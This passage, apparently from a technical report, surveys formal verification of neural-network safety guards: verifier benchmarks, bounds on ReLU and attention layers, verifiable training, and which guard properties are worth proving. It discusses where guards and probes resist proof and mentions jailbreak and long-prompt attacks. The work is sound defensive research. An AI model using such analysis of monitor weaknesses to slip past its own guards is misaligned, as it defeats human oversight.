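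Weaker verifiers gained more. PyRAT, which came third in both years, went from 40 to 163 proofs on the database and video-streaming networks after its team switched to a machine with a GPU.

In 2017, Reluplex needed hours for many of the ACAS Xu properties and timed out on several. α,β-CROWN now settles all 186 ACAS Xu queries within two minutes each, and many of them in about two seconds.

### Why parameter count is a poor guide

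VGG-16 is by far the largest network in the table, and α,β-CROWN proved all 18 of its properties. Fifteen proofs took 9 to 26 seconds, and the other three took about 18 minutes each. On the CIFAR-100 classifiers, which are at least 36 times smaller, the verifier left 40 of 200 queries undecided after 100 seconds.

The specifications explain much of the difference. Some VGG-16 specifications let only one pixel change, while the CIFAR-100 specifications let every pixel change at once. VGG-16 is a convolutional network, in which each first-layer neuron reads only a small patch of the image, so changing one pixel can affect only the neurons whose patches include it. The other first-layer neurons keep the same values, so the verifier doesn't need to analyze them.

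A verifier that can handle a large network may fail on a much smaller one. The smallest network in the table, with 275 parameters, models a drone together with its controller, and its specifications require the drone to be stable over large parts of its range of motion. PyRAT proved none of the 68 true properties of this network, although it proved 15 of the 18 for VGG-16, which has 138 million parameters. The time limits account for part of this difference, since PyRAT had about 27 seconds per query for the drone and took at least 34 seconds for each of its VGG-16 proofs.

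### What makes a query hard

Unstable neurons are the most direct source of difficulty, and a benchmark called ReluSplitter tests their effect. According to Ladner and colleagues, its designers add unstable neurons to a network without changing the function it computes, which makes the same property harder to prove.

The toy guard from the previous section shows how this can happen. Its third neuron was always on, which reduced the score to

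f = h₁ + h₂ − x₁ + 0.5

α-CROWN proved that this is at least 0.5. Any number x₁ equals ReLU(x₁) − ReLU(−x₁), so the same guard can also take the form

f = h₁ + h₂ − ReLU(x₁) + ReLU(−x₁) + 0.5

The function is unchanged, but it now has four unstable neurons instead of two. The score subtracts ReLU(x₁), so CROWN must replace that neuron by its upper line, (x₁ + 1)/2. Writing α₃ for the slope of the lower line for ReLU(−x₁), the bound becomes

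f ≥ (α₁ + α₂ − α₃ − 0.5)x₁ + (α₁ − α₂)x₂

The constant has disappeared, so even the best slopes give a lower bound of exactly 0. The specification requires a score above zero, so the verifier now returns "unknown". Splitting ReLU(x₁) into an on case and an off case restores the bound to 0.5 in both cases. α,β-CROWN settled all 120 ReluSplitter queries in 2026, while PyRAT settled 94 and Bright, another branch-and-bound verifier, settled 82.

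The width of the region and the number of inputs together determine how many neurons are unstable. Take a first-layer neuron whose input is c at the centre of the region, and let each of the network's inputs move by up to ε in either direction. The neuron's input then ranges over

c − ε‖w‖₁ to c + ε‖w‖₁

where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute weights on the inputs that can move. The neuron is unstable if |c| is less than ε‖w‖₁. Suppose the weights average 0.02 in size and ε is 0.01. With five inputs, as in ACAS Xu, the neuron's input can move by only 0.001. With the 4,096 activations of a probe, it can move by 0.82, which is enough to make many more neurons unstable.

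A wider range also makes each approximation worse. For a neuron whose input lies between −r and r, the upper line overshoots the ReLU by as much as r/2. Doubling the width of the region therefore doubles the error for neurons whose input range was already centred on zero, as well as making more neurons unstable.

When a network has few inputs, the verifier can split the input region into small boxes, as the previous section described. This helps explain why lattice networks with up to 67 million parameters are manageable. They have only two inputs, and many of their weights are zero. α,β-CROWN took about eight seconds on the largest ones in the benchmark.

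Depth compounds all these errors, because each layer starts from the loose ranges of the one before. Vorobyov and Ilyushin note that the width of interval bounds can grow like ρᵏ over k layers, where ρ measures how much the absolute values of the weights stretch a range. If ρ is 3, six layers multiply the width by 729. CROWN's linear formulas limit this growth but don't eliminate it.

The kind of neuron matters too. The binary traffic-sign networks use units that output only −1 or 1, and no verifier proved any property of them. This is partly because most of the properties are false. α,β-CROWN found counterexamples to 36 of them, and the other nine remain undecided.

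### Memory and multiple GPUs

Verifying a network takes far more memory than running it. CROWN stores the coefficients of its linear formulas as well as the weights. The formula for the toy guard's score had only two coefficients, one for x₁ and one for x₂. But the verifier also needs limits on every unstable neuron inside the network, and each limit has its own formula. For two neighbouring layers of h neurons, that can mean h formulas with h coefficients each, as many numbers as in the weight matrix between them.

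Vorobyov and Ilyushin measured memory use on a network with 4,096 inputs and one hidden layer of 262,144 neurons. The first layer's weights occupy about 4 gigabytes. Running CROWN on a batch of 2,048 inputs took almost 27 gigabytes, which is more memory than α,β-CROWN's GPU had in the competition.

In June 2026, they adapted two methods for spreading this load over several GPUs. Both come from the training of large language models.

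Tensor parallelism divides the weights, the coefficients and the arithmetic among the GPUs. With two GPUs, peak memory per GPU fell from 26.8 to 13.5 gigabytes. In deeper networks, however, the method falls back on interval propagation for some of the inner bounds, to avoid constant communication between the GPUs. This fallback caused the large losses of precision described in the previous section. With only two weight layers, the bounds matched the single-GPU ones almost exactly.

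Fully sharded data parallelism divides only the stored weights. Just before a layer is needed, every GPU assembles the full weight matrix from the pieces, and it deletes the matrix straight afterwards. The arithmetic doesn't change, so the bounds are identical down to the last bit. For a network with d layers of width h, on P GPUs, Vorobyov and Ilyushin estimate the peak memory as

one GPU: (d + C)h²

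tensor parallelism: (d + C)h²/P

fully sharded: (d/P + 1 + C)h²

where C is the number of coefficient matrices in memory at the same time. With four layers, two GPUs and C = 2, these come to 6h², 3h² and 5h². The measured savings from full sharding were larger than this estimate, at 34–39% of peak memory on wide networks, probably because the formula leaves out various overheads. The method also works with branch and bound, and it produced a complete proof for the larger of the CIFAR-100 networks.

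Neither method removes the main bottleneck in branch and bound, which is storing the slopes α. Every unstable ReLU needs its own slope in every subproblem, so a network with 10,000 unstable ReLUs and 10,000 subproblems in memory needs 100 million slopes for a single bound on the output. Optimising the limits inside the network as well multiplies that number again. Dividing the weights among more GPUs does not reduce the number of slopes.

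More memory also doesn't reduce the number of subproblems in a proof. Extra GPUs can work through a billion of them faster, but each additional split can still double the total.

### Verifying a network in parts

Another way to save memory is to cut the network in two and verify the parts separately. This is an example of assume-guarantee reasoning, a standard technique in software verification that Duong and colleagues, who develop NeuralSAT, have adapted to neural networks. Suppose the first part computes z = h(x) and the second part computes the score g(z). The verifier chooses a set S of intermediate values and proves two statements:

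for every x in X, h(x) lies in S

for every z in S, ψ holds of g(z)

Together they prove the original specification, and the verifier never has to hold the whole network in memory.

Everything depends on the choice of S. Suppose we cut the toy guard just after its three ReLUs. The simplest S is the box from interval propagation, in which h₁, h₂ and h₃ each lie between 0 and 2. The second statement then fails, because the score is −0.5 at h₁ = h₂ = 0 and h₃ = 2. No input produces those values, so this counterexample is spurious. A better S uses a single inequality:

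h₁ + h₂ − h₃ ≥ −1

The first part satisfies it, since h₁ is at least (x₁ + x₂)/2, h₂ is at least (x₁ − x₂)/2, and h₃ is x₁ + 1. The second part then gives a score of at least −1 + 1.5 = 0.5, which completes the proof. In a large network, finding an S that is both simple and tight enough can be as hard as the original problem.

The obvious place to split a text classifier is between the backbone and the head. A certificate for the head proves that it gives the required output for every vector in some set S. A guarantee about text also requires a proof that the backbone turns every relevant text into a vector in S.

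### Training a network to be verifiable

The discussion so far has assumed a fixed network, but developers can also train networks to be easier to verify.

The most common approach uses interval propagation during training. For each training example, the algorithm computes the worst score that interval bounds allow within a small region around it, then adjusts the weights to improve that score. This pushes the network towards weights for which even crude bounds are good enough for verification.

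The toy guard shows why this can reduce accuracy. Its interval bound is −0.5, so training would push it up. The easiest way is to increase the constant in the score from 1.5 to 2.1. The interval bound becomes 0.1, which proves the specification. But every other score also rises by 0.6, so the guard may start to flag harmless inputs outside the region. Real training has better options, but the same trade-off applies.

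Ladner and colleagues report results for six convolutional image classifiers trained with a recent method of this kind, which combines the interval objective with training on adversarial examples. CIFAR-10 is a set of small photographs in ten classes. At a radius of 2/255, each colour value of each pixel may change by up to two of its 255 steps. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the network classifies correctly and for which α,β-CROWN proves that no change within the radius alters the answer.

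| Images and radius | Network | Standard accuracy | Certified accuracy | Timeouts at 1,000 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CNN-7 | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | CNN-7 | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% |
| Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 | CNN-7 | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% |
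| Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% |

Making a network verifiable lowers its accuracy substantially. The first network in the table classifies 83.54% of CIFAR-10 images correctly, while ordinary classifiers get well over 95% right. On 17.5% of all the images, the network gives the right answer but has no certificate. Timeouts account for at most 6.58 of those 17.5 points, so at least about 11% of all the images have a real counterexample within the radius.

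At the same radius, the verifier may be the limiting factor for the wide network. The wide network's certified accuracy is lower than the narrow one's, but it would reach 74.6% if every query that timed out were true, compared with 72.6% for the narrow network. The wide network may therefore be more robust, but α,β-CROWN could not determine whether it is.

The networks trained for the larger radius of 8/255 time out less often, even though their regions are four times as wide. This is probably because their training gave up more accuracy to make the bounds tight. Widening the region makes a given network harder to verify, but training can more than offset this.

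Across all six networks, 2,994 of 60,000 queries (4.99%) timed out. Run one after another, those queries would take almost 35 days without producing an answer.

A guard could tolerate only a small part of this loss in accuracy. Anthropic's final system in *Constitutional Classifiers++* refuses 0.05% of production traffic. If training for verifiability added one percentage point of false alarms, refusals would rise about twentyfold. The loss might be much smaller for a guard than for image classifiers, since a guard usually makes a single yes-or-no decision, but the image results give no way to estimate it.

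### Limiting how fast the score can change

Verifying a Lipschitz-bounded network doesn't require a search over ReLU settings. A function has Lipschitz constant L if moving the input by a distance r never changes the output by more than Lr. If a guard with this constant gives an input a positive score s, every input closer than s/L also gets a positive score, so the proof takes one division, however many neurons the guard has.

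For a linear probe, the Lipschitz constant L is the length of the weight vector, and the resulting radius is exact. For a deeper network, L is hard to compute exactly but easy to bound from above. A ReLU never increases the distance between two inputs, so L is at most the product of the largest stretching factors of the weight matrices. Designers can keep every factor at or below 1 during training, which prevents the product from growing with depth.

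The product can be much too large if training doesn't control it. In the toy guard, both layers have a stretching factor of √3, so L = 3, while the true constant within the box is 1. At the origin, where the score is 0.5, the product gives a certified radius of only about 0.17, compared with 0.5 from the true constant. Forcing every layer to have a small factor makes the estimate more useful but restricts the functions the network can learn.

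### Guarantees by construction

Some architectures enforce a chosen property directly. In Francobaldi and Lombardi (2025), in *SMLE*, the network has a large backbone that computes a vector z and a linear head that computes the output. Between them sits a clipping step:

z̄ = max(lower(x), min(upper(x), z))

The network also learns two much simpler functions, which set lower and upper limits on the vector the head receives. Because these limits hold whatever the backbone computes, the verifier can ignore the backbone and check only the head and the two simple functions. If all three are linear, and linear inequalities define the property, the check takes polynomial time.

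For example, the toy probe from the first section computes the score 2z₁ − z₂ + 0.5, which is at least 0.5 whenever z₁ is between 0.5 and 1 and z₂ is between 0 and 1. If the clipping limits keep z₁ and z₂ in those ranges for every input in the region, the probe flags all of those inputs, even if the backbone has billions of parameters.

The check is conservative, because a counterexample may use a clipped vector that the backbone never produces. During training, Francobaldi and Lombardi search for counterexamples after each ordinary update and adjust the head's weights to remove them. At the end of training, they repeat this until none are left or they reach a limit on attempts. The property is guaranteed for every input in the region only if none are left. In their experiments, the method consistently achieved the guarantees, with slightly lower accuracy than a baseline that corrects the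 training data and the network's outputs. Their analysis doesn't yet fully cover rounding errors.

This design suits a guard with a large backbone and a small head, but the simple functions must determine from the raw input which limits apply, so the region where each limit applies needs a simple description too. An inequality can express "the aircraft is closer than 500 metres". It is much harder to find a simple description for "the user is asking for help with a nerve agent", which is the kind of condition the backbone was trained to recognise.

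### Which guards are within reach

Linear probes are easy to verify. They have no ReLUs, so the one-line calculation from the previous section gives an exact answer over any box of activations. For the 188,000-weight probe in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, the calculation takes a fraction of a second.

Small ReLU networks that take activations or sentence vectors as input are also realistic targets. The malware classifiers in the competition are a useful comparison, with about 4,000 inputs and up to 1.5 million parameters. α,β-CROWN settled all 150 queries on them. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic verifier that uses CROWN and α-CROWN without branching, settled 149. A probe on 4,096 activations could be just as easy to verify if the input region is narrow enough, but a region worth certifying may not be that narrow.

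Google DeepMind's probe for Gemini is a borderline case. For a single token, its two layers have 200 ReLUs, fewer than an ACAS Xu network has. But the probe scores windows of ten tokens, so a verifier would have to handle 2,000 ReLUs and, at 4,096 activations per token, about 41,000 inputs. The probe also divides by a sum of attention weights, which a verifier for ReLU networks can't treat as another linear layer. Proofs about the part that processes a single token look feasible, but verifying the complete probe is much harder.

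For text classifiers and reward models built on language models, the competition results support verifying only the head. The smaller BERT has fewer parameters than VGG-16, but it is a transformer, and α,β-CROWN left 77 of 200 queries undecided on vision transformers with fewer than 80,000 parameters.

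## Why transformer guards are harder to verify

Most text classifiers are transformers, so the first premise needs separate evidence for them. In the 2026 competition, α,β-CROWN left 77 queries undecided on vision transformers with only two or three layers. A vision transformer treats patches of an image as tokens, so its core operation, attention, is the same as in a text classifier. Attention is the main reason transformers are hard to verify.

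### What attention computes

A ReLU network multiplies its activations only by fixed weights. An attention layer also multiplies activations by each other. For every token, it computes three vectors: a query q, a key k and a value v. The score between tokens i and j is

sᵢⱼ = qᵢ · kⱼ / √d

where d is the length of the query and key vectors (64 in BERT). A function called softmax turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1:

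aᵢⱼ = exp(sᵢⱼ) / Σₗ exp(sᵢₗ)

The output for token i is the weighted average Σⱼ aᵢⱼvⱼ. Each layer runs several of these calculations, called heads, in parallel. It then passes each token through a small ordinary network and normalises (rescales) the results.

When the input can vary within a region, the queries, keys, attention weights and values all vary. The verifier then has to bound products of two uncertain numbers, both in the attention score q · k and in the weighted value aᵢⱼvⱼ.

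### Bounding a product

Take one entry of a query and one of a key, each between −1 and 1. The graph of qk is a saddle, and CROWN-style methods need a plane that lies above it everywhere. There are two natural choices:

P₁ = q − k + 1

P₂ = −q + k + 1

Subtracting qk shows that both are valid:

P₁ − qk = (1 + q)(1 − k)

P₂ − qk = (1 − q)(1 + k)

None of these factors can be negative inside the box, so neither plane falls below the saddle. But each plane is tight only near two of the box's four edges. At q = 1 and k = −1, P₁ gives 3, while P₂ gives the true value, −1. At the opposite corner, P₂ gives 3 and P₁ is exact.

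Taking whichever plane is lower at each point would cut the largest error from 4 to 1, but the result has a crease, so it is no longer a plane. Trying both planes for every product would double the number of combinations with each additional product.

Branch and bound also works less well here than on ReLUs, where a split removes the error completely. The largest error of a single plane above a product is

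(width of q's range) × (width of k's range)

so cutting q's range in half only halves the error. Ladner and colleagues report that α,β-CROWN can branch on curved functions such as this one, but it may need a long series of splits to make the error small enough. That probably contributed to the 77 undecided queries.

### Softmax and normalisation

Softmax behaves quite regularly, although it looks like a harder function than a product. If two tokens have scores between −1 and 1, each attention weight lies between about 0.12 and 0.88. If both tokens also have a value of 1, the output must be exactly 1, because the weights add up to 1. Interval propagation treats the weights as independent, so it only bounds the output between about 0.24 and 1.76. A verifier can avoid most of this error by keeping the constraint that the weights add up to 1.

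Ataei (2026) proved in *Conic Certification of Transformer Attention* that softmax is not the source of the difficulty. If every score moves by at most 0.1, the changes in the weights add up to at most 0.1, however many tokens there are. When each score can vary independently within its own interval and the values are fixed, sorting is enough to find the worst case.

The query–key product makes verification hard. Even with one attention head and two tokens that vary within boxes, finding the exact worst case is NP-hard. Once the attention scores can vary by a moderate amount, no efficient method can always estimate the worst case to within 0.5% of the output's range, unless P = NP.

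An efficient algorithm can find the exact worst case for a single attention head if the query is fixed, or if each token comes from a short list, such as a word and its synonyms. With ten tokens and eight candidates for each, there are about a billion possible sentences, but the algorithm needs only about 600 scores. This doesn't extend to a whole network, because after the first layer each token's vector depends on the entire sentence and no longer comes from a short list.

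Normalisation causes a different problem. It subtracts the average of a token's activations and divides by their standard deviation. If the verifier's lower limit on the standard deviation is close to zero, the range it calculates for the result can be enormous. In *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) found that interval propagation through this step in a small BERT model gave ranges about 10¹⁵ wide. They avoid this by using the fact that, before the final learned rescaling, no normalised activation can exceed √(d − 1) in size, where d is now the number of activations per token. For 128 activations, that is about 11.3. Other researchers train models that skip the division, which makes verification easier but changes the network.

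### Depth and sentence length

Each head computes up to n² scores for a sentence of n tokens, and in BERT each score is a sum of 64 products. The smaller BERT has 12 layers with 12 heads each, so the scores alone take about 590,000 products for an 8-token sentence and 2.4 billion for the model's maximum of 512 tokens.

Bounding these products one at a time adds up worst cases that can't all happen together. For example, x² − x² is always zero. But if x lies between −1 and 1, a verifier that bounds the two terms separately gets an upper limit of 1 for x² and 0 for −x², so it allows a total of 1. Ataei showed that every method that handles one operation at a time has this weakness, including CROWN with any choice of slopes. Ataei's method bounds a whole head at once. Its bounds on GPT-2, a 124-million-parameter language model from 2019, were tighter than those from CROWN and α-CROWN on every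 head, typically by a factor of 4 to 20.

Errors also grow faster with depth than in a ReLU network. Doubling the ranges of both q and k quadruples the error of their product instead of doubling it, and the wider ranges carry over to the next layer.

### Choosing between the two planes

Liu, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement*, found a way to use both planes without trying every combination. Their method, BuFFeT, starts by writing the lower of the two planes as

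P₁ − ReLU(P₁ − P₂)

If P₁ is higher, the ReLU equals the difference and the expression reduces to P₂. Otherwise the ReLU is zero and P₁ remains. Verifiers already know how to put a line of slope α below a ReLU, and doing so here gives a single plane:

(1 − α)P₁ + αP₂

Any α from 0 to 1 gives a sound bound. In the example, α = 0 gives P₁, α = 1 gives P₂, and α = 0.5 gives a flat plane at height 1, whose largest error is 2 instead of 4.

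The best α depends on the rest of the network. Suppose a later layer computes qk + q − k, which never exceeds 1. P₁ gives an upper bound of 5, while P₂ gives the exact bound of 1. If the layer computed qk − q + k instead, these bounds would be swapped. The standard method for transformers, published in 2020, always uses P₁.

BuFFeT comes in two versions. The faster one picks α = 0 or α = 1 by comparing the largest positive and negative values of P₁ − P₂. These values are always equal in size under the published formulas, so the rule as written always produces a tie. The faster version's measured gains may therefore come from how the program breaks ties. The slower version optimises every α, as α-CROWN does.

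Liu and colleagues tested BuFFeT on ten sentiment classifiers, which label a review as positive or negative. Eight were transformers with one, two, three or six layers, trained on film reviews (SST) or business reviews (Yelp). The other two were versions of TinyBERT, a compact four-layer BERT. They ran 140 tasks on each model, 1,400 in all. In each task, they let the vector for one word in a sentence vary and searched for the largest radius at which the verifier could prove that the label stayed the same.

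With one layer, BuFFeT was about as good as the 2020 method. At six layers, the slower version certified radii up to 3.6 times as large, and on TinyBERT up to about 2.7 times. It did worse than the older method on only one task. The cost was high:

| Model | Average time per task, 2020 method | Average time per task, slower BuFFeT |
|---|---|---|
| One layer, SST | 0.06 s | 5.8 s |
| Three layers, SST | 1.05 s | 102 s |
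| Six layers, SST | 11 s | 974 s |
| Six layers, Yelp | 8 s | 673 s |
| TinyBERT, SST | 4.3 s | 281 s |

Huang, Wei and colleagues (2026) had success with a similar idea in *Parameterized Abstract Interpretation for Transformer Verification*. They interpolated between existing linear bounds and also found that the benefit grew with depth. Better planes clearly help, but the 3.6-fold improvement is relative to a weak baseline and doesn't show that the certified radius is large enough to cover a change of word. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their regions may contain few meaningful words, a problem known as the embedding gap. Their eight standard models also omit the division in normalisation.

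### Certifying attention patterns

Another approach builds on zonotopes to keep more information about how the quantities depend on each other. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) also uses zonotopes to verify language models. A zonotope consists of a centre and a list of directions, each multiplied by a factor between −1 and 1. Two quantities that depend on the same input share the same factor, and passing a zonotope through a linear layer adds no approximation error.

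Suppose that q and k both equal the factor β, which ranges from −1 to 1. Their product, β², is never negative, but a verifier that uses only the ranges of q and k has to allow for values as low as −1. Zhang and colleagues use a richer kind of zonotope, the constrained polynomial zonotope, which can represent β² exactly and include conditions such as attention weights adding up to 1.

The main question is whether the token that receives the most attention stays the same throughout a region of inputs. If it does, that would show that the attention head keeps playing the same role when the input changes slightly. Softmax preserves the order of the attention scores, so the verifier only has to show that one score stays above the others, without bounding the softmax.

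Deeper layers need an approximation. Zhang and colleagues treat all the earlier layers as one function and replace it with its linear approximation around the original input. An eight-token input to GPT-2 has 6,144 numbers. The method keeps the 128 directions with the largest effect and puts everything else, including the linear approximation's error, into a remainder.

The table compares the share of cases the method reports as certified with the share that survived a strong attack. The second share is an upper limit on what a sound verifier could certify. In every case, all eight tokens can vary at once, and the radius is the most that any single number in their vectors can change.

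| Model and property | Radius | Reported as certified | Survived attack | CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-tiny (4.4 million parameters), attention in layer 2 | 0.002 | 92.5% | 95.0% | 51.2% |
| GPT-2 (124 million), attention in layer 1 | 0.001 | 70.2% | 72.7% | 43.5% |
| GPT-2, attention in layer 2 | 0.001 | 47.9% | 78.1% | 0.2% |
| GPT-2, attention in layer 3 | 0.001 | 27.1% | 62.5% | 4.2% |
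| GPT-2 medium (355 million), attention in layer 2 | 0.0005 | 41.1% | 90.9% | 0.8% |
| GPT-2 medium, attention in layer 2 | 0.001 | 13.5% | 83.1% | 0.0% |
| BERT-tiny, final sentiment label | 0.002 | 95% | 98% | – |
| GPT-2, predicted next token | 0.002 | 40% | 90% | – |

Verifying GPT-2 medium took about 45 minutes per input, and its figures come from only three inputs. The layer 3 result for GPT-2 comes from a single input. Verifying BERT-tiny's final label took 0.7 seconds, but that model has two layers and classifies only 71% of its validation sentences correctly.

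The results beyond the first layer depend on an estimate of the remainder, so they are not proofs in the usual sense. Zhang and colleagues sample points in the region, take the largest error they find and multiply it by a safety factor. With a factor of 1.5, attacks changed GPT-2's prediction in two cases that the method had certified. The researchers then raised the factor to 2 for GPT-2 and found no counterexamples in 450 checks of final outputs on the two models. But failed attacks don't prove that no counterexample exists, and because the method gives no probability of error, the results aren't probabilistic certificates either.

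Zhang and colleagues also derive a mathematically guaranteed remainder. In a four-layer test model, it was at least 75 times as large as the sampled one, and over 1,000 times in the deepest layer, so the resulting bounds would probably be loose enough to certify almost nothing.

The first-layer results, which don't depend on sampling, also contain an anomaly. One test checks whether a chosen token keeps at least 20% of the attention. At a radius of 0.005 on GPT-2, the method certified 85.4% of the cases, but only 44.8% survived the attack. Zhang and colleagues say the attack found counterexamples in cases their method had certified. A sound method can't certify a case that has a counterexample, so either this test has an error or the two figures refer to different things.

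The regions are also too small to cover replacing even one word, since radii of 0.001 to 0.002 are only 3–7% of the distance to the nearest different token. A stable attention pattern doesn't guarantee a stable verdict either, because the values and all the later layers also affect the output.

### Recurrent models and unlimited context

A transformer stores a key and a value for every earlier token, so verification becomes more expensive as the text gets longer. Recurrent models such as Mamba compress everything they have read into a state of fixed size. In the simplest case, each number in the state follows the rule

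hₜ = aₜhₜ₋₁ + uₜ

where aₜ is between 0 and 1 and controls how much the model remembers, and uₜ carries the new information. Suppose aₜ is always 0.9 and uₜ lies between −0.1 and 0.1. If the state starts at zero, it can never leave the range from −1 to 1, because 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 = 1. This bound holds after ten tokens or ten million.

*Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) extended this argument to Mamba and similar models with several layers. If the ranges of aₜ and uₜ are known at each step, the recurrence adds no error to the interval bounds. Other recurrent models can add error. In one of the paper's examples, a two-dimensional state rotates by 45 degrees and shrinks by 15% at each step. The true state stays bounded, but the interval bounds on it widen by about 20% per step.

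The certificates can cover a document preceded by any number of copies of a chosen passage, with different small changes in each copy. Another version covers every context made from a chosen set of tokens, but in tests it was useful mainly when the set contained a single token.

These certificates address a real attack on guards, in which the attacker buries a harmful request in a very long prompt. But Xie and Alanwar tested them only on small models. After special training, models of one simple type kept most of their certificates, with over 80% accuracy on every run. Mamba's accuracy fell below 78% on two of three runs. The bounds also depend on the model forgetting old tokens, and some of the models retained no detectable trace of a document after 4,096 tokens. A guard that forgets so quickly might miss a harmful request near the start of a prompt.

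No comparable result exists for transformers, but the method could apply to the part of a guard that combines scores over time. For example, an exponential moving average of a probe's scores follows the same rule, mₜ = 0.9mₜ₋₁ + 0.1sₜ. If the initial average and every token's score are below the threshold, the average stays below the threshold for a prompt of any length.

### Replacing a transformer by an automaton

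*From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (Agarwal, Faizi and colleagues, 2026) proposes verifying a simpler model, a weighted automaton, in place of the transformer. A weighted automaton has a fixed number of states and a matrix for each token, and it scores a text by multiplying the matrices of the text's tokens in order. Algorithms for analysing weighted automata have existed for decades.

The first step is to rewrite attention as a recurrent model that keeps two running totals, the sum of exp(q · kᵢ)vᵢ and the sum of exp(q · kᵢ). Dividing the first by the second gives the output of attention. *A One-Layer Decoder-Only Transformer is a Two-Layer RNN* (2024) had already described such an equivalence. The published construction mistakenly divides by the second total twice, but this is easy to fix.

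A more serious limitation is that both totals use the query of the last token. When another token arrives, the query changes and the model must recompute the totals from the beginning so, unlike Mamba, it has no fixed-size memory of the text. The construction also covers only one attention layer and leaves out the small ordinary network that follows attention in a real transformer.

The second step is to learn an automaton from a table of the model's outputs. The table has a row and a column for every string up to some maximum length. GPT-2's vocabulary has 50,257 tokens, so there are about 2.5 billion two-token strings, and a table covering them would need more than 6 × 10¹⁸ entries.

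Finally, a statistical test checks whether the automaton and the original model produce similar distributions of text. If the test accepts, it gives at most a probabilistic certificate, with a stated confidence, that the two are close. With a tolerance of 0.01 on the distance that Agarwal and colleagues use, the probabilities they assign to a set of strings can still differ by half a percentage point. That may be acceptable for describing typical behaviour, but an attacker can look for rare strings on which the two models differ. So far, the proposal is a theoretical connection and not a practical way to verify a guard.

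### What can be proved from end to end

The strongest sound results are for models smaller than BERT, which has 110 million parameters. Liu and colleagues' experiments suggest that a developer could prove, in several minutes per sentence, that a four- to six-layer guard's verdict on that sentence stays the same when the vector for one word moves slightly. The proof would not cover other sentences, and the range of vectors it covers might not include a single replacement word. Zhang and colleagues worked with a GPT-2 model of BERT's size, but their results rely on sampled error estimates and inputs of eight tokens. None of these studies gives a sound end-to-end certificate for a full 12-layer BERT.

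The first obstacle to verifying an 8-billion-parameter guard is memory. The weights alone need 32 gigabytes at the usual 32-bit precision, more than the GPU running α,β-CROWN in the competition could hold. Spreading the work over several GPUs, as Vorobyov and Ilyushin did, would help with storage but wouldn't tighten the bounds. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers, and the results for GPT-2 medium, a model less than a twentieth of its size, had already become weak by the second layer.

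No current method can prove a useful property of such a guard over a continuous region of its inputs. A developer can still check a finite list of texts by running the guard on each one, or verify only the head for a chosen set of vectors from the backbone.

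## Which properties are worth proving

The argument's second premise is that someone can precisely state a property worth having. The image benchmarks described so far mostly use one property, that small changes to an input leave the verdict the same. It is convenient because nobody has to describe what the input means. Other properties come closer to what an operator wants from a guard but take more care to define. In the definitions below, f is the guard's score, and the guard flags an input when f is above zero.

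### Properties of one region

Local robustness means that the verdict stays the same near a chosen input x₀:

for every x with |xᵢ − x₀ᵢ| ≤ ε for all i, f(x) and f(x₀) give the same verdict

If x₀ is the vector of a known jailbreak that the guard catches, a certificate shows that no small change to the vector gets the jailbreak through. But the definition only requires the guard's answer to stay the same, whether or not it is correct. If the guard misses the jailbreak at x₀, a certificate proves that it also misses everything nearby.

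Correct classification of a region fixes the answer in advance. Let H be a region of harmful inputs and B a region of benign ones:

for every x in H, f(x) > 0

for every x in B, f(x) ≤ 0

For a guard against chemical weapons, the region H might surround the vectors of known requests for help with nerve agents, and the region B might surround the vectors of chemistry homework. If the two regions overlap, no guard can satisfy both conditions.

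### Properties that compare two inputs

Monotonicity means that more evidence of harm never lowers the score. If S is the set of inputs that count as evidence, the condition is:

if x′ᵢ ≥ xᵢ for every i in S, and x′ᵢ = xᵢ for every other i, then f(x′) ≥ f(x)

The final score in Constitutional Classifiers++ is monotone in its two parts, because both have positive weights. The toy guard with three ReLUs is not monotone in its inputs. Its score is 0.5 plus the larger of |x₁| and |x₂|, so when x₂ is 0, raising x₁ from −1 to 0 lowers the score from 1.5 to 0.5.

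The hard part is choosing S, because a single activation inside a language model rarely means anything as simple as "evidence of harm". Monotonicity suits guards whose inputs already have a meaning, such as a monitor that combines the scores of several probes. *NLP Verification* (Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues, 2024) describes an earlier attempt to state a similar property for text, under which deleting words should never make a classifier more confident. That property would be wrong for some guards, since deleting "not" from "do not mix these two chemicals" should probably raise the score.

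Bounded sensitivity limits how fast the score can change:

|f(x′) − f(x)| ≤ L × (distance between x and x′)

A Lipschitz bound, described earlier as a shortcut to proving robustness, can also be worth proving for its own sake. In Constitutional Classifiers++, the probe's score has a weight of 0.55 in the combined score, so an attacker who can shift the probe's score by at most 0.2 and can't affect the text classifier can move the combined score by at most 0.11.

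Bounded sensitivity allows a boundary between verdicts and limits only how steeply the score changes across it. Requiring the same verdict for any two inputs within ε of each other, everywhere in a large box, would rule out every guard except one that gives a single verdict throughout the box. A guard that gives both verdicts somewhere in the box must have a boundary between them, and points on either side of that boundary can be arbitrarily close together.

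Invariance means that irrelevant features make no difference. If N is the set of irrelevant inputs, the condition is:

if x and x′ differ only in N, then f(x′) = f(x)

A monitor shouldn't score a command differently because of an irrelevant feature, such as the user's time zone. A linear probe satisfies this condition exactly when its weights on the irrelevant features are zero. An irrelevant feature, such as the language of the prompt, might instead correspond to a direction u in the activations. The condition is then w · u = 0, where w is the probe's weight vector, and a developer can enforce it by removing the component of w along u. Experiments are needed to test whether u captures the language of the prompt and nothing else.

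### Properties that compare two networks

Operators often replace a guard with a retrained version, or with a quantised one, whose weights use fewer digits. They may want a proof that the new guard g stays close to the old one:

for every x in X, |f(x) − g(x)| ≤ δ

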